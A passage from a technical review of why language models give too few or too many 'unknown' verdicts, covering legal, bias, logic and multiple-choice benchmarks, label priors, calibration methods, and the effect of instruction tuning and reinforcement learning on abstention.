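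These rates may not hold for the models that the public uses. The commercial models ran on a partner company's own computers, and Ling and colleagues warn that they therefore performed very differently from the public versions.

### Overrulings stated in the text

Models can easily miss a proof in a logic puzzle, but they have also answered "unknown" when a document states the answer. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision overruled the earlier one, meaning that the court declared that the earlier decision should no longer be followed. It includes only cases in which a majority of the court explicitly stated this.

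They gave each model the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words long, and asked whether it had overruled the earlier one. The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true". These are the results for the two best models:

| Model | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 |
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 |

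Gemini answered "unknown" for more than half the pairs. It can't have overlooked the overruling in all of them, because in another task it had the same text and had to name the overruled case or cases without help, and it succeeded for 173 of the 236 pairs. Even if these included all 100 pairs that it later confirmed, it named the right case but did not confirm it for at least 73 pairs. At most five of those answers were "false", so for at least 68 pairs, Gemini named the right case when asked an open question and then answered "unknown" when the question supplied that name.

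The wording of the two questions may explain part of this difference. "Which case was overruled?" presupposes that a case was overruled, so a model only has to find the best candidate. "Did this case overrule that one?" doesn't presuppose this, so the model has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The two-option prompt for logic puzzles is like the first question because it presupposes that the premises settle whether the claim is true or false.

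Gemini still gave definite answers to some questions. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both Gemini and GPT-5 correctly answered "false" every time. An earlier court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet, so the dates alone settle the question. The researchers think most of the models required too much certainty before confirming an overruling.

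GPT-5 rarely abstained, but it answered "false" for 55 overrulings that the text stated. For a lawyer, that may be the more dangerous error, because "false" suggests that the old decision still stands, while "unknown" at least suggests checking. The study can't show which model was better at judging the evidence, because it included no decisions that left the question open, and a model that answered "true" every time would have scored 100% on the main question. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

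### A bias test with "cannot be determined" among the options

One reason developers want models to answer "cannot be determined" is to keep them from filling gaps in the context with stereotypes. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether they do. According to Inspect Evals' *BBQ* page, its questions cover nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the United States. Each question comes in two versions, one with too little context to answer it and one with enough.

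Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example in which new members of a book club meet two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the model is asked which one was forgetful. The short version doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that names the older organiser has relied on a stereotype. The longer version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the correct answer is the 22-year-old.

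The table shows the accuracy of four recent Claude models, tested without a system prompt. The last column gives the highest possible production ratio, assuming that both versions are equally common and that every error on the longer version was a "cannot be determined" answer.

| Model | Too little context | Enough context | Production ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 1.10 |
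| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 1.26 |

All four models almost always answered "cannot be determined" when that was correct, but they made mistakes on 10% to 28% of the questions that the context answered. In some of these mistakes, the models may have named the wrong person. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when naming the right person would have confirmed a stereotype than when it would have contradicted one, so at least some of the mistakes were false unknowns. Its bias score was −0.91%, where 0 means no bias.

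Near-perfect scores on ambiguous questions are weak evidence that a model can recognise missing information elsewhere. The *BBQ* page from AIMS, a Stanford lab that has collected results for 81 models, marks the benchmark as saturated. Its questions are easy to recognise because they mention two people from different social groups and ask which one has some unflattering trait. Training against stereotypes has probably made models especially cautious about such questions. That caution may not extend to medical questions with a missing detail, on which recall in AbstentionBench fell almost to zero.

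A model that scores 100% on the ambiguous questions may also be too cautious. If it required twice as much evidence before naming anyone, it would still score 100% on those questions, and only its score on questions whose context contains the answer would fall. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored the same on the ambiguous questions, but Opus 5 made nearly twice as many mistakes when the context contained the answer.

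### Ability and threshold

How often a model misuses "Unknown" depends on its ability to tell open claims from settled ones and on its threshold, meaning how open a claim must seem before the model answers "Unknown". Raising the threshold leads the model to answer "Unknown" to fewer settled claims but "true" or "false" to more open ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Improving the model's ability to tell the claims apart can reduce both errors.

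Suppose a model gives each claim a low, middle or high score for how open it seems. These invented numbers show its scores for 100 settled and 100 open claims:

| Score | Settled claims | Open claims |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 10 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 |
| High | 10 | 60 |

The model could answer "Unknown" only when the score is high, or also when it is in the middle. If its definite verdicts on settled claims are always right, the two thresholds have these results:

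| Answers "Unknown" when the score is | Recall | Settled claims called "Unknown" | Production ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10% | 0.70 | 75% |
| Middle or high | 90% | 40% | 1.30 | 75% |

The model seems to collapse open questions into true or false with the first threshold and to overuse "Unknown" with the second, even though its scores and accuracy are the same in both cases. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an unfounded definite verdict does twice as much harm as a false "Unknown", the first threshold leads to 2 × 40 + 10 = 90 units of harm and the second to 2 × 10 + 40 = 60.

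Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint sights and sounds, offers a measure of ability that is separate from the threshold:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-unknown rate)

The false-unknown rate is the share of settled claims that the model calls "Unknown", and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If the scores of settled and open claims form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the scores don't distinguish the two kinds of claim. In the invented example, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 at the first threshold and 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 at the second.

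The table uses this measure to compare results for newer models with the older FOLIO results. The d′ values were calculated for this report from the published figures. The last row pools the three commercial models and both logic datasets.

| Test | Recall | False-unknown rate | Production ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on FOLIO | 59% | 8% | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B on FOLIO | 43% | 28% | 1.00 | 0.4 |
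| Models tested by Ling and colleagues | 85% | 35% | 1.43 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o answered "Unknown" too rarely and the newer models did so too often, but they separated open claims from settled ones about equally well. They differed mostly in their threshold for answering "Unknown". Mistral-7B was by far the worst at separating the two kinds of claim. The comparison is rough because the newer models were also tested on FLD, whose long proofs make settled claims look open. On such puzzles, better reasoning would also improve d′, the measure of this separation, because a model that finds more proofs would call fewer settled claims "Unknown".

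Prompts can greatly change how readily a model answers "Unknown". *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on claims from FLD and FOLIO, half of which were open. With a prompt that explained the three labels, GPT-4o was right on 63% of the settled claims and 27% of the open ones. When the prompt listed the labels without explaining them, it was right on 12% of the settled claims and 70% of the open ones, but its overall accuracy fell only from 45% to 41%. Adding worked examples shifted Gemini 2.0 Flash in the other direction. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 88% on settled claims and fell from 67% to 18% on open ones, for an overall gain of less than 3 points. The researchers call this a "bias shift" rather than a real improvement.

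Versions of the same model can differ in the same way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Counting only correct answers could therefore make the newer model seem more knowledgeable when it may mainly be answering more often.

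## Training text, label priors and competition between answers

A model can reason soundly about a claim and still give the wrong label, because it outputs the most probable label. "Unknown" might be improbable because people rarely wrote it as a verdict in the training text, because the model favours other labels before it reads the claim, or because some of its probability goes to other answers. These explanations predict different errors and different repairs.

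### Few examples in the training text

The argument from training text has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People seldom write down that a passage leaves a question open.
2. A language model gives more probability to answers that often followed similar text in its training data.
3. Therefore, models give the third verdict too little probability.

The first premise is a plausible conjecture. Someone who searches a manual without finding an answer usually looks elsewhere and doesn't record the failure, and people who write quizzes choose questions they can answer. But habits differ between kinds of text. Medical reviews often conclude that the evidence is insufficient, and about a third of the caption pairs in Bowman and colleagues' dataset are neutral. Counting words wouldn't be enough to test the premise, because "unknown" on a form and "false" in a computer program aren't verdicts about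 a passage.

The second premise has some direct support. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, sort texts into 14 equally common topics. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a topic more often if the topic's name was more common in Google's word counts, with a correlation of 0.67. Squaring the correlation suggests that name frequency accounts for about 45% of the variation in how often it chose each topic.

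Base models have learned only from such text, so they should be especially reluctant to answer "Unknown" if a shortage of third verdicts were the main cause. But in the experiments by Ling and colleagues, the larger base models chose "Unknown" for settled claims about as often as their instruction-tuned versions did. Listing "Unknown" in the prompt may make up for its rarity in training. The shortage is a more convincing explanation for questions such as "Which cabin is Carla in?", where nothing in the prompt suggests declining.

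### Words that give the label away

Training data can also teach a system to associate labels with accidental patterns in people's wording. In *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses from Bowman and colleagues' caption pairs, known as SNLI. Without the premises, the classifier should have scored no better than chance, about 33%, but it scored 64%. It scored 51% on MultiNLI, a later dataset that includes fiction, travel writing and telephone calls.

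The clues come from how paid workers wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, many wrote that "nobody is" doing the thing it described, and this phrase pointed to contradiction by 222 to 1. For entailed sentences they removed detail, replacing a group of people with "some humans". For neutral sentences they added a detail the caption didn't mention, as in "a tall human".

Systems trained on the full pairs learned these clues too. One that processed the two sentences separately scored 70%, and still scored 50% after Tan and colleagues shuffled the premises so they no longer matched their hypotheses. The same shuffling lowered the score of a stronger system, which compared the sentences in detail, from 88% to 40.5%. Removing the 20% of training pairs with the most obvious clues lowered the hypothesis-only score only from 64% to 56%, so many clues remained.

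Data written by language models contains even stronger clues to the label. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on SNLI. Of GPT-4's hypotheses containing "friends", 94% were neutral. For Mistral's hypotheses, the figure was 98% for both "may" and "could".

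Such clues are a particular problem for the third verdict. *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* points out that entailment and contradiction each require a specific relationship between two sentences, while neutral means that neither relationship is present. A word such as "tall" can show that a worker was trying to write a neutral sentence, but no word in a text can show that a relationship is absent. A system that learned this clue would get many neutral captions right but could not distinguish "Carla is aboard" from "Ana is aboard", which differ only in the name.

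That paper's results are weak evidence that absence is hard to learn, because one stage of training gave neutral a weight of 0.15, against 0.55 for entailment and 0.30 for contradiction. This weighting may have contributed to the model's low recall on neutral pairs.

Current language models still respond to surface clues. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5.1 on two sets of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs, each with equal numbers of the three labels. An automatic measure rated the paired sentences as very similar in meaning in one set and very different in the other. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

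| Sentence pairs | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction | Production ratio for neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 40.7% | 24.0% | 35.2% | 0.72 |
| Very different | 24.7% | 44.0% | 31.3% | 1.32 |

The same model answered "cannot be determined" too rarely when the sentences were similar and too often when they were different. Some of this may come from the answer key, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a very differently worded sentence follows. But the result is still a reason not to describe a model as having one general tendency to avoid or overuse the label.

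Sun and colleagues then wrote 6,000 pairs in which five clues all pointed to entailment. The hypothesis was short, repeated most of the premise's words, was similar to the premise in meaning, contained a word such as "might", and used "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. GPT-5.1 got 55.8% of these pairs right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 61.1%. Longer reasoning raised those scores by only 1.3 and 2.3 points. Errors were more common on neutral and contradictory pairs than on entailments.

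The neutral items in this test are disputable. They are labelled neutral because the premise includes a name such as Alex without indicating whether Alex is a man, while the hypothesis uses "he". Many readers would assume that "he" means Alex and answer "entailment". This ambiguity can't explain the errors on contradictions, but it makes the test a poor measure of how often models miss a genuinely open claim.

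### A head start for some labels

The second explanation concerns the label prior, a model's preference for a label before it looks at the item:

1. The probability of a label depends on the model's prior for it and on how well the item supports it.
2. The prior for the third label is low.
3. Therefore, the third label loses unless the item supports it strongly.

Suppose a model's priors are 0.50 for "True", 0.45 for "False" and 0.05 for "Unknown", and that the item favours "Unknown" over each of the others by three to one. Multiplying each prior by its support and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the model's probabilities:

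| Label | Prior | Support | Prior × support | Probability | After dividing out the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| False | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Unknown | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The model answers "True", with a probability of 0.45 against 0.14 for "Unknown", although the item itself favours "Unknown". The prior for "True" is ten times the prior for "Unknown", so the model would answer "Unknown" only if the item favoured it by more than ten to one. Dividing each probability by its prior and rescaling makes "Unknown" more probable than "True".

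A low prior for "cannot be determined" isn't always a mistake. If only one in 20 of a user's questions is really open, "True" is the best guess on evidence this weak. Dividing out the prior means assuming all three labels are equally common.

Strong evidence makes the prior almost irrelevant. Suppose a model has proved that the premises leave "Carla is aboard" open, and that this proof favors "Unknown" by a thousand to one. With the same priors, "Unknown" then has a probability of 0.98. Label priors therefore matter most when a model has to answer without working the problem out, or when its reasoning is inconclusive.

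### Measuring the head start

Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple way to estimate these priors, called contextual calibration. They replaced the item in the prompt with something that had no content, such as "N/A", and read the label probabilities. In one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would have given 50%. The method divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the empty one:

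score(label) = P(label | item) / P(label | "N/A")

The label with the highest score wins. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three empty inputs.

On a small three-way inference test, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 48.2% without worked examples, and from 59.6% to 65.0% with eight. These figures combine all three labels, so they don't show whether accuracy on the third label improved.

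The estimate applies to only one prompt, because the prompt creates part of the preference. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the worked examples, and especially those near the end. When most examples were positive but the last was negative, a small version of the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. A prompt with only true and false examples could lower the prior for "Unknown" in the same way.

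An empty input can also give a misleading estimate of the prior when a task compares two sentences. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that when "N/A" replaces both sentences, a model may lean towards "entailment", perhaps because the two are identical, which makes the measured prior for entailment too high. Batch calibration avoids this by averaging a model's scores over a batch of real items. But if most claims in the batch really cannot be determined, a high average for "Unknown" is correct, and removing it would cause errors.

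*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore treats batch calibration as a way to locate a bias and does not recommend it as a fix for deployed systems. The paper also shows that, for a task with two labels, several of these methods compute a score for each item and answer "positive" if the score exceeds a threshold. They differ only in how they choose the threshold. In signal detection theory terms, they move the threshold without changing how well the model separates the two labels.

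Other methods estimate more than one fixed prior. *Task Calibration* (2024) also asks the model for a label from the premise alone and from the hypothesis alone, then favours labels that depend on both sentences. This should reduce the effect of clues such as "nobody is". *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the prior changes from one query to the next, so a single correction misses part of the bias.

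The length of a label can matter too. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for a bias between short and long labels by using the probability of the whole label. The probability of "cannot be determined" is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If these were 0.35, 0.90 and 0.90, the phrase would have a probability of about 0.28, below 0.30 for "True", even though "cannot" was the more probable first word. Averaging the token probabilities can overcorrect. Once a model has written "cannot", the rest of the phrase may be nearly certain, which would raise the average even if "cannot" itself was improbable.

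Sun and colleagues tried two of these corrections on their pairs with five misleading clues. Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the test data. The table shows accuracy when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model | No correction | Domain-context calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.2% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.7% | 46.9% | 47.0% |
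| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 39.8% | 41.9% |

The corrections helped the smallest model but did almost nothing for the two larger ones, even though every item had clues that pointed to entailment and the corrections made entailment uniformly less likely. This suggests that the larger models' scores no longer separated the three labels well enough for one adjustment per label to help.

A fixed prior also can't explain some errors in the earlier tests. For mixed groups, the models tested by Nakshbandi and colleagues answered "Neither" far more often to "The hearts were red" than to "The hearts weren't red". The label and the facts were the same in both cases, so a low prior for "Neither" could lower both rates but not cause the gap between them. The gap must come from how the models interpreted the sentences.

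### One verdict in several wordings

A verdict can also lose because the model divides its probability among several ways of expressing it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem, using "computer" and "PC" as an example of two words for the same thing. Applied to the third verdict, the argument is:

1. People can express the third verdict in many ways, while "True" and "False" have fewer common alternatives.
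2. A program or model that picks the single most probable wording doesn't add these alternatives together.
3. Therefore, the third verdict can lose even when it has the most probability in total.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to its possible answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| True | 0.30 |
| False | 0.22 |
| Unknown | 0.20 |
| Cannot be determined | 0.16 |
| Not enough information | 0.12 |

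The last three wordings have a combined probability of 0.48, but "True" is chosen because it has the highest single probability, 0.30. Adding the three probabilities before choosing would give the third verdict. Drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would give it 48% of the time.

Holtzman and colleagues' own correction compares each option's probability with how likely that option usually is in the same kind of task, rather than adding the wordings together. Suppose "Unknown" usually has a probability of 0.05 but has 0.20 on a particular question, while "True" usually has 0.25 and has 0.30. "Unknown" is at four times its usual level and "True" at only 1.2 times, so the correction selects "Unknown". Like contextual calibration, this divides out a prior.

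*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that such competition can't change an answer if the total probability of all unlisted wordings is smaller than the gap between the two most probable listed options. In the example, if a test lists only "True", "False" and "Unknown", the unlisted wordings have a total probability of 0.28 and the gap between "True" and "False" is 0.08, so competition can change the answer, and it does. If the model had put 98% of its probability on the three labels, competition could change the answer only if the top two were within two percentage points of each other.

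Instruction-tuned models often meet that condition. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) gave models texts in which the numbers fixed the probability of each possible next word, such as "red" or "blue". After adding together the probabilities of variants such as "red" and "Red", the paper found almost all the probability on the expected words. Synonyms should therefore take little probability from "Unknown" when a prompt lists it as one of three permitted labels.

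Experiments by Ling and colleagues support this. Renaming the "Unknown" option with synonyms or letter labels did not much change how often models chose it. If models strongly preferred particular words, or if wordings competed heavily, the option's name should have mattered more. One model wrote that it would use the arbitrary word "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", so it had evidently reached the verdict before choosing the word. But the renaming experiments used only settled claims, so they show only what affects false unknowns. A different name might still matter for open claims that a model would otherwise call true or false.

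Competition between answers could matter more when the prompt lists no labels, though it wouldn't always favour a definite answer. A model asked for Carla's cabin number can decline in dozens of ways, which divide the probability of declining between them. But it can also invent hundreds of numbers, and if no single number is likely, they divide their probability too.

### The least wrong option

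A different kind of competition takes place between options that mean different things:

1. When a model chooses from a list, it compares the options and picks the one that fits best.
2. "None of the above" has no content of its own that could fit the question.
3. Therefore, an option that is nearly right can beat it even when every other option is wrong.

Tests that offer "None of the above" as an option may help explain errors with the "cannot be determined" verdict. The two answers aren't the same, but both require a model to reject something that looks plausible.

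In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the above" in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects. The 28 models typically scored 30% to 50% lower, even though they wrote out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores stayed close to the original ones when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, so the option lowered scores mainly when it was the correct answer.

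Mathematics was among the least affected subjects, with an average drop of 18% on the college-level questions. The researchers suggest that a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't listed. In subjects such as business ethics, it has to compare the options, and one will usually look best.

Some of the errors may be reasonable answers. For example, if a question asks what to call an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and "a fetus" is missing from the options, "an embryo" is nearly right. The researchers tried to exclude such questions by having GPT-4o select suitable ones, but people agreed with its selections only 72% of the time in a sample of 200.

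Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation more directly in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered correctly in every order of the options, which removes most lucky guesses. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option in the MMLU questions, GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23%, slightly less than the 25% expected from random choice among four options.

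They also turned each option into a separate question about whether it was correct. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct options and 58% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options and 27% of the wrong ones. These models had consistently picked the right answer from the list even though they also accepted some of the alternatives. Removing the best option would then leave another that the model already accepted as correct.

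A model that accepts a false statement shown alone has misjudged that statement, or at least applied too loose a standard, so the fault goes beyond how the models chose between labels. Competition between answers didn't create this misjudgment, though it may turn it into an error on the multiple-choice question.

The wording of the last option mattered in the tests by Tam and colleagues. Llama 8B correctly chose "None of the above" 32% of the time, but "Answer not found" only 13% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 48% and 38%. Part of the gap may arise because "Answer not found" is an odd way to say that every option is wrong. Renaming "Unknown" had only a small effect in the tests by Ling and colleagues, who used newer models and explained in the prompt that a claim could be undetermined. Clear instructions may reduce the effect of the label's name.

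Training can shift the balance between options. Tam and colleagues used two methods to train Llama 3 8B on questions with and without "None of the above". The better method, which taught the model to prefer correct responses to incorrect ones, raised accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when the option was wrong. The average rose by about 10 points, so choosing the option more often explains only part of the gain.

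### First tokens and written answers

Much of the evidence for label priors and competing wordings comes from the probabilities of possible answers rather than from full replies. A common shortcut is to look only at the first token. This worked well for earlier models, which could continue a prompt ending in "Answer:" with a label. But a chatbot may begin with "Sure!" or "The premises don't mention Carla". In that case, comparing the probabilities of "True", "False" and "Unknown" as the first word means comparing three openings that the model was unlikely to use.

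In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the option with the most probable first letter differed from the one in the model's written answer. On MMLU, the two differed for 51% of Llama 2 7B's replies and 9% of Mixtral's. Llama's accuracy was 41% by its written answers and 35% by its first letters. On a set of opinion questions, Llama's two answers differed up to 66% of the time. Some of these disagreements arose because the model declined to answer in its full reply, which the first letter alone couldn't show.

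A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to MMLU questions. For Llama 2 and Gemma, this changed up to nearly 70% of the answers read from first tokens, but far fewer of the written ones. For Mistral, about a quarter of the answers changed under either reading. Mistral also sometimes wrote that no option was correct when the prompt hadn't offered that choice. In those cases, a first-token reading limited to the listed letters would have recorded a definite answer.

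These models are old, but newer ones give another reason for caution. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) studied how Gemma 4 31B begins its solutions to mathematical word problems. The instruction-tuned version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. Forcing it to start with the 20th most likely token, which had a probability of about three in ten million, barely changed its accuracy. For the base model, the same change lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%. The high probability of the tuned model's first token reflected a habit of style and was a poor guide to which solution would be correct.

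Label priors and competing wordings are thus better explanations for models that must give a label immediately than for models that reason first. They can still influence the label after the reasoning, but the text usually points strongly to one answer by then. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, erred by missing the proof about Kendra. Once it had concluded that the facts were insufficient, "Unknown" was the natural next word under almost any label prior.

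### What recalibration and rewording can repair

Each explanation predicts that a different change should help, and that some errors will remain:

| Possible cause | Change that should help | Errors that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Few third verdicts in training text | List the third verdict in the prompt and explain it | Misjudging which claims are open |
| A low label prior | Divide out the prior | Open claims that the model scores like settled ones |
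| Several wordings of the same verdict | Require one fixed label, or add the wordings together | Cases where "True" beats all the wordings combined |
| A nearly right option | Have the model work out its answer before it sees the options | Wrong options that the model accepts even on their own |

Recalibration works best if a model gives the third label too rarely but is usually right when it does, as GPT-4o did on FOLIO. It would do little for a model like Mistral-7B, which gave the label frequently enough but often applied it to the wrong claims.

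Anyone who recalibrates a model also needs to know roughly how common open claims will be. A correction fitted to a test in which a third of the claims are open would wrongly label many claims unknown in a collection where almost all are settled. Surface clues also affect the answers, so raising GPT-5.1's prior for "neutral" would reduce its shortage of "neutral" answers on very similar sentences but worsen its excess on very different ones.

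Rewording the prompt can help if the model's reasoning concludes that the answer cannot be determined but its final answer is true or false. It can also help indirectly by clarifying the task, for example by stating whether a record is complete. But renaming the label alone can't correct a conclusion the model has already got wrong. GPT-4, for example, translated syllogisms into logic correctly but then answered "contradiction" where neither conclusion followed, so the fault was in the step from the premises to the verdict.

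## Instruction tuning and rewards for definite answers

Each stage of training after pretraining can change how readily a model says that a question has no answer. Measurements only partly support the obvious explanation, which is that the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, makes models less likely to say so. This effect is suspected because a model rewarded only for correct answers gets no reward for saying that it has none.

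### Abstention at each stage of training

Kirichenko and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on versions of Tülu 3 from successive training stages and on the Llama 3.1 base models it was built on. The table shows average accuracy on answerable questions and average recall on unanswerable ones for the 8 and 70 billion parameter models.

| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Recall, 70B |
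|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Instruction tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Instruction tuning and preference training raised recall in most of the benchmark's six scenarios but lowered it for underspecified contexts, where a necessary detail is missing. Most of that drop came during instruction tuning. Twelve of the benchmark's 30 subsets test underspecified contexts, which probably explains why the small model's average hardly changed at that stage.

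The exception matters more here than the averages because an underspecified context is the AbstentionBench case most like "Carla is aboard". Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that public instruction-tuning data contain few requests with a missing detail. If nearly every example pairs a request with a full response, a model can learn to give one even when the request leaves out information it needs.

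The final stage rewarded Tülu for solving mathematics problems and for following instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues stress that abstention got worse at this stage, but average recall fell by only 2 points in the small model and 1 point in the large one. Since their automatic judge errs on about one reply in eight, such small drops are weak evidence that the reward harmed abstention.

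Training data seems to matter at least as much as the training stage. Meta also made its own assistant from the 8-billion-parameter base model, using several rounds of instruction tuning and preference training. That assistant had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu, although Tülu answered more questions correctly. At 70 billion parameters, the two were within 2 points of each other.

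### Reasoning models

The drop is much larger in models that developers have trained to write long chains of reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the assistants from which their developers had built them:

| Reasoning model | Parent model | Accuracy, parent → reasoning | Recall, parent → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
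| s1.1 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

The losses of 20 and 28 points average 24, so the abstract's "24%" evidently means percentage points. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects these models specialise in.

Both models learned to reason by imitating solutions that another model had written, so rewards for correct answers did not directly cause the loss. They may have picked up the habit of giving definite answers from a model that had learned from rewards, or they may have seen too few solutions that end in "this can't be solved". OpenAI's o1, which learned from rewards, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

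The test set-up may also account for part of the gap. The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens, and for s1.1 they then added the words "Final Answer:", which invite a definite answer. In one test, s1.1 had to work out how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving when it was 3 metres above the ground. The sentences before the question were missing, including the one that gave the ladder's length. The model detected the omission, tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the four listed options, and answered 6√2 metres per second.

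More reasoning did not reliably increase abstention. When the researchers raised s1.1's limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of incomplete word problems and fell on another. Changing o1's reasoning effort setting had no consistent effect. On incomplete graduate-level science questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

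A later comparison, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), avoids the forced ending by letting models from six families write up to 10,000 tokens. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary assistants did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas the reasoning versions did worse on the unanswerable ones. The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than 83 human participants given questions from the same benchmarks.

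### How a reward can remove "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the better attempts more probable. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for the group of attempts from that attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

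Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a solvable problem. Three are correct, four are wrong and one is "I don't know". The table shows the results under two rewards:

| Attempt | Correct earns 1, anything else 0 | Correct earns 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.29 | +1.12 |
| Wrong answer | −0.77 | −0.99 |
| "I don't know" | −0.77 | +0.59 |

With the first reward, training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If every problem in the training set has an answer, "I don't know" never earns a reward, and training can only lower its probability by comparing it with successful attempts. Adding a penalty for wrong answers makes training discourage them more than "I don't know."

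Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested what happens in practice. They trained four small open models on competition mathematics, using a different algorithm but a similar reward:

- 1 for the correct answer to a problem that has one
- 1 for "I don't know" in reply to a problem that has no answer
- 0 for anything else

The ordinary training set contained only problems with answers, so the second line never applied. Every problem still came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

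After this training, the models almost never answered "I don't know". On incomplete word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. Across four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, the rate after training was 2% or less in nine of the 12 cases, and never above 16%. The models had not refused often before training, so the reward removed a tendency that was already weak. These rates count only responses with the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required box, so they exclude responses that explained in other words why the problem was unsolvable.

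### Adding problems that have no answer

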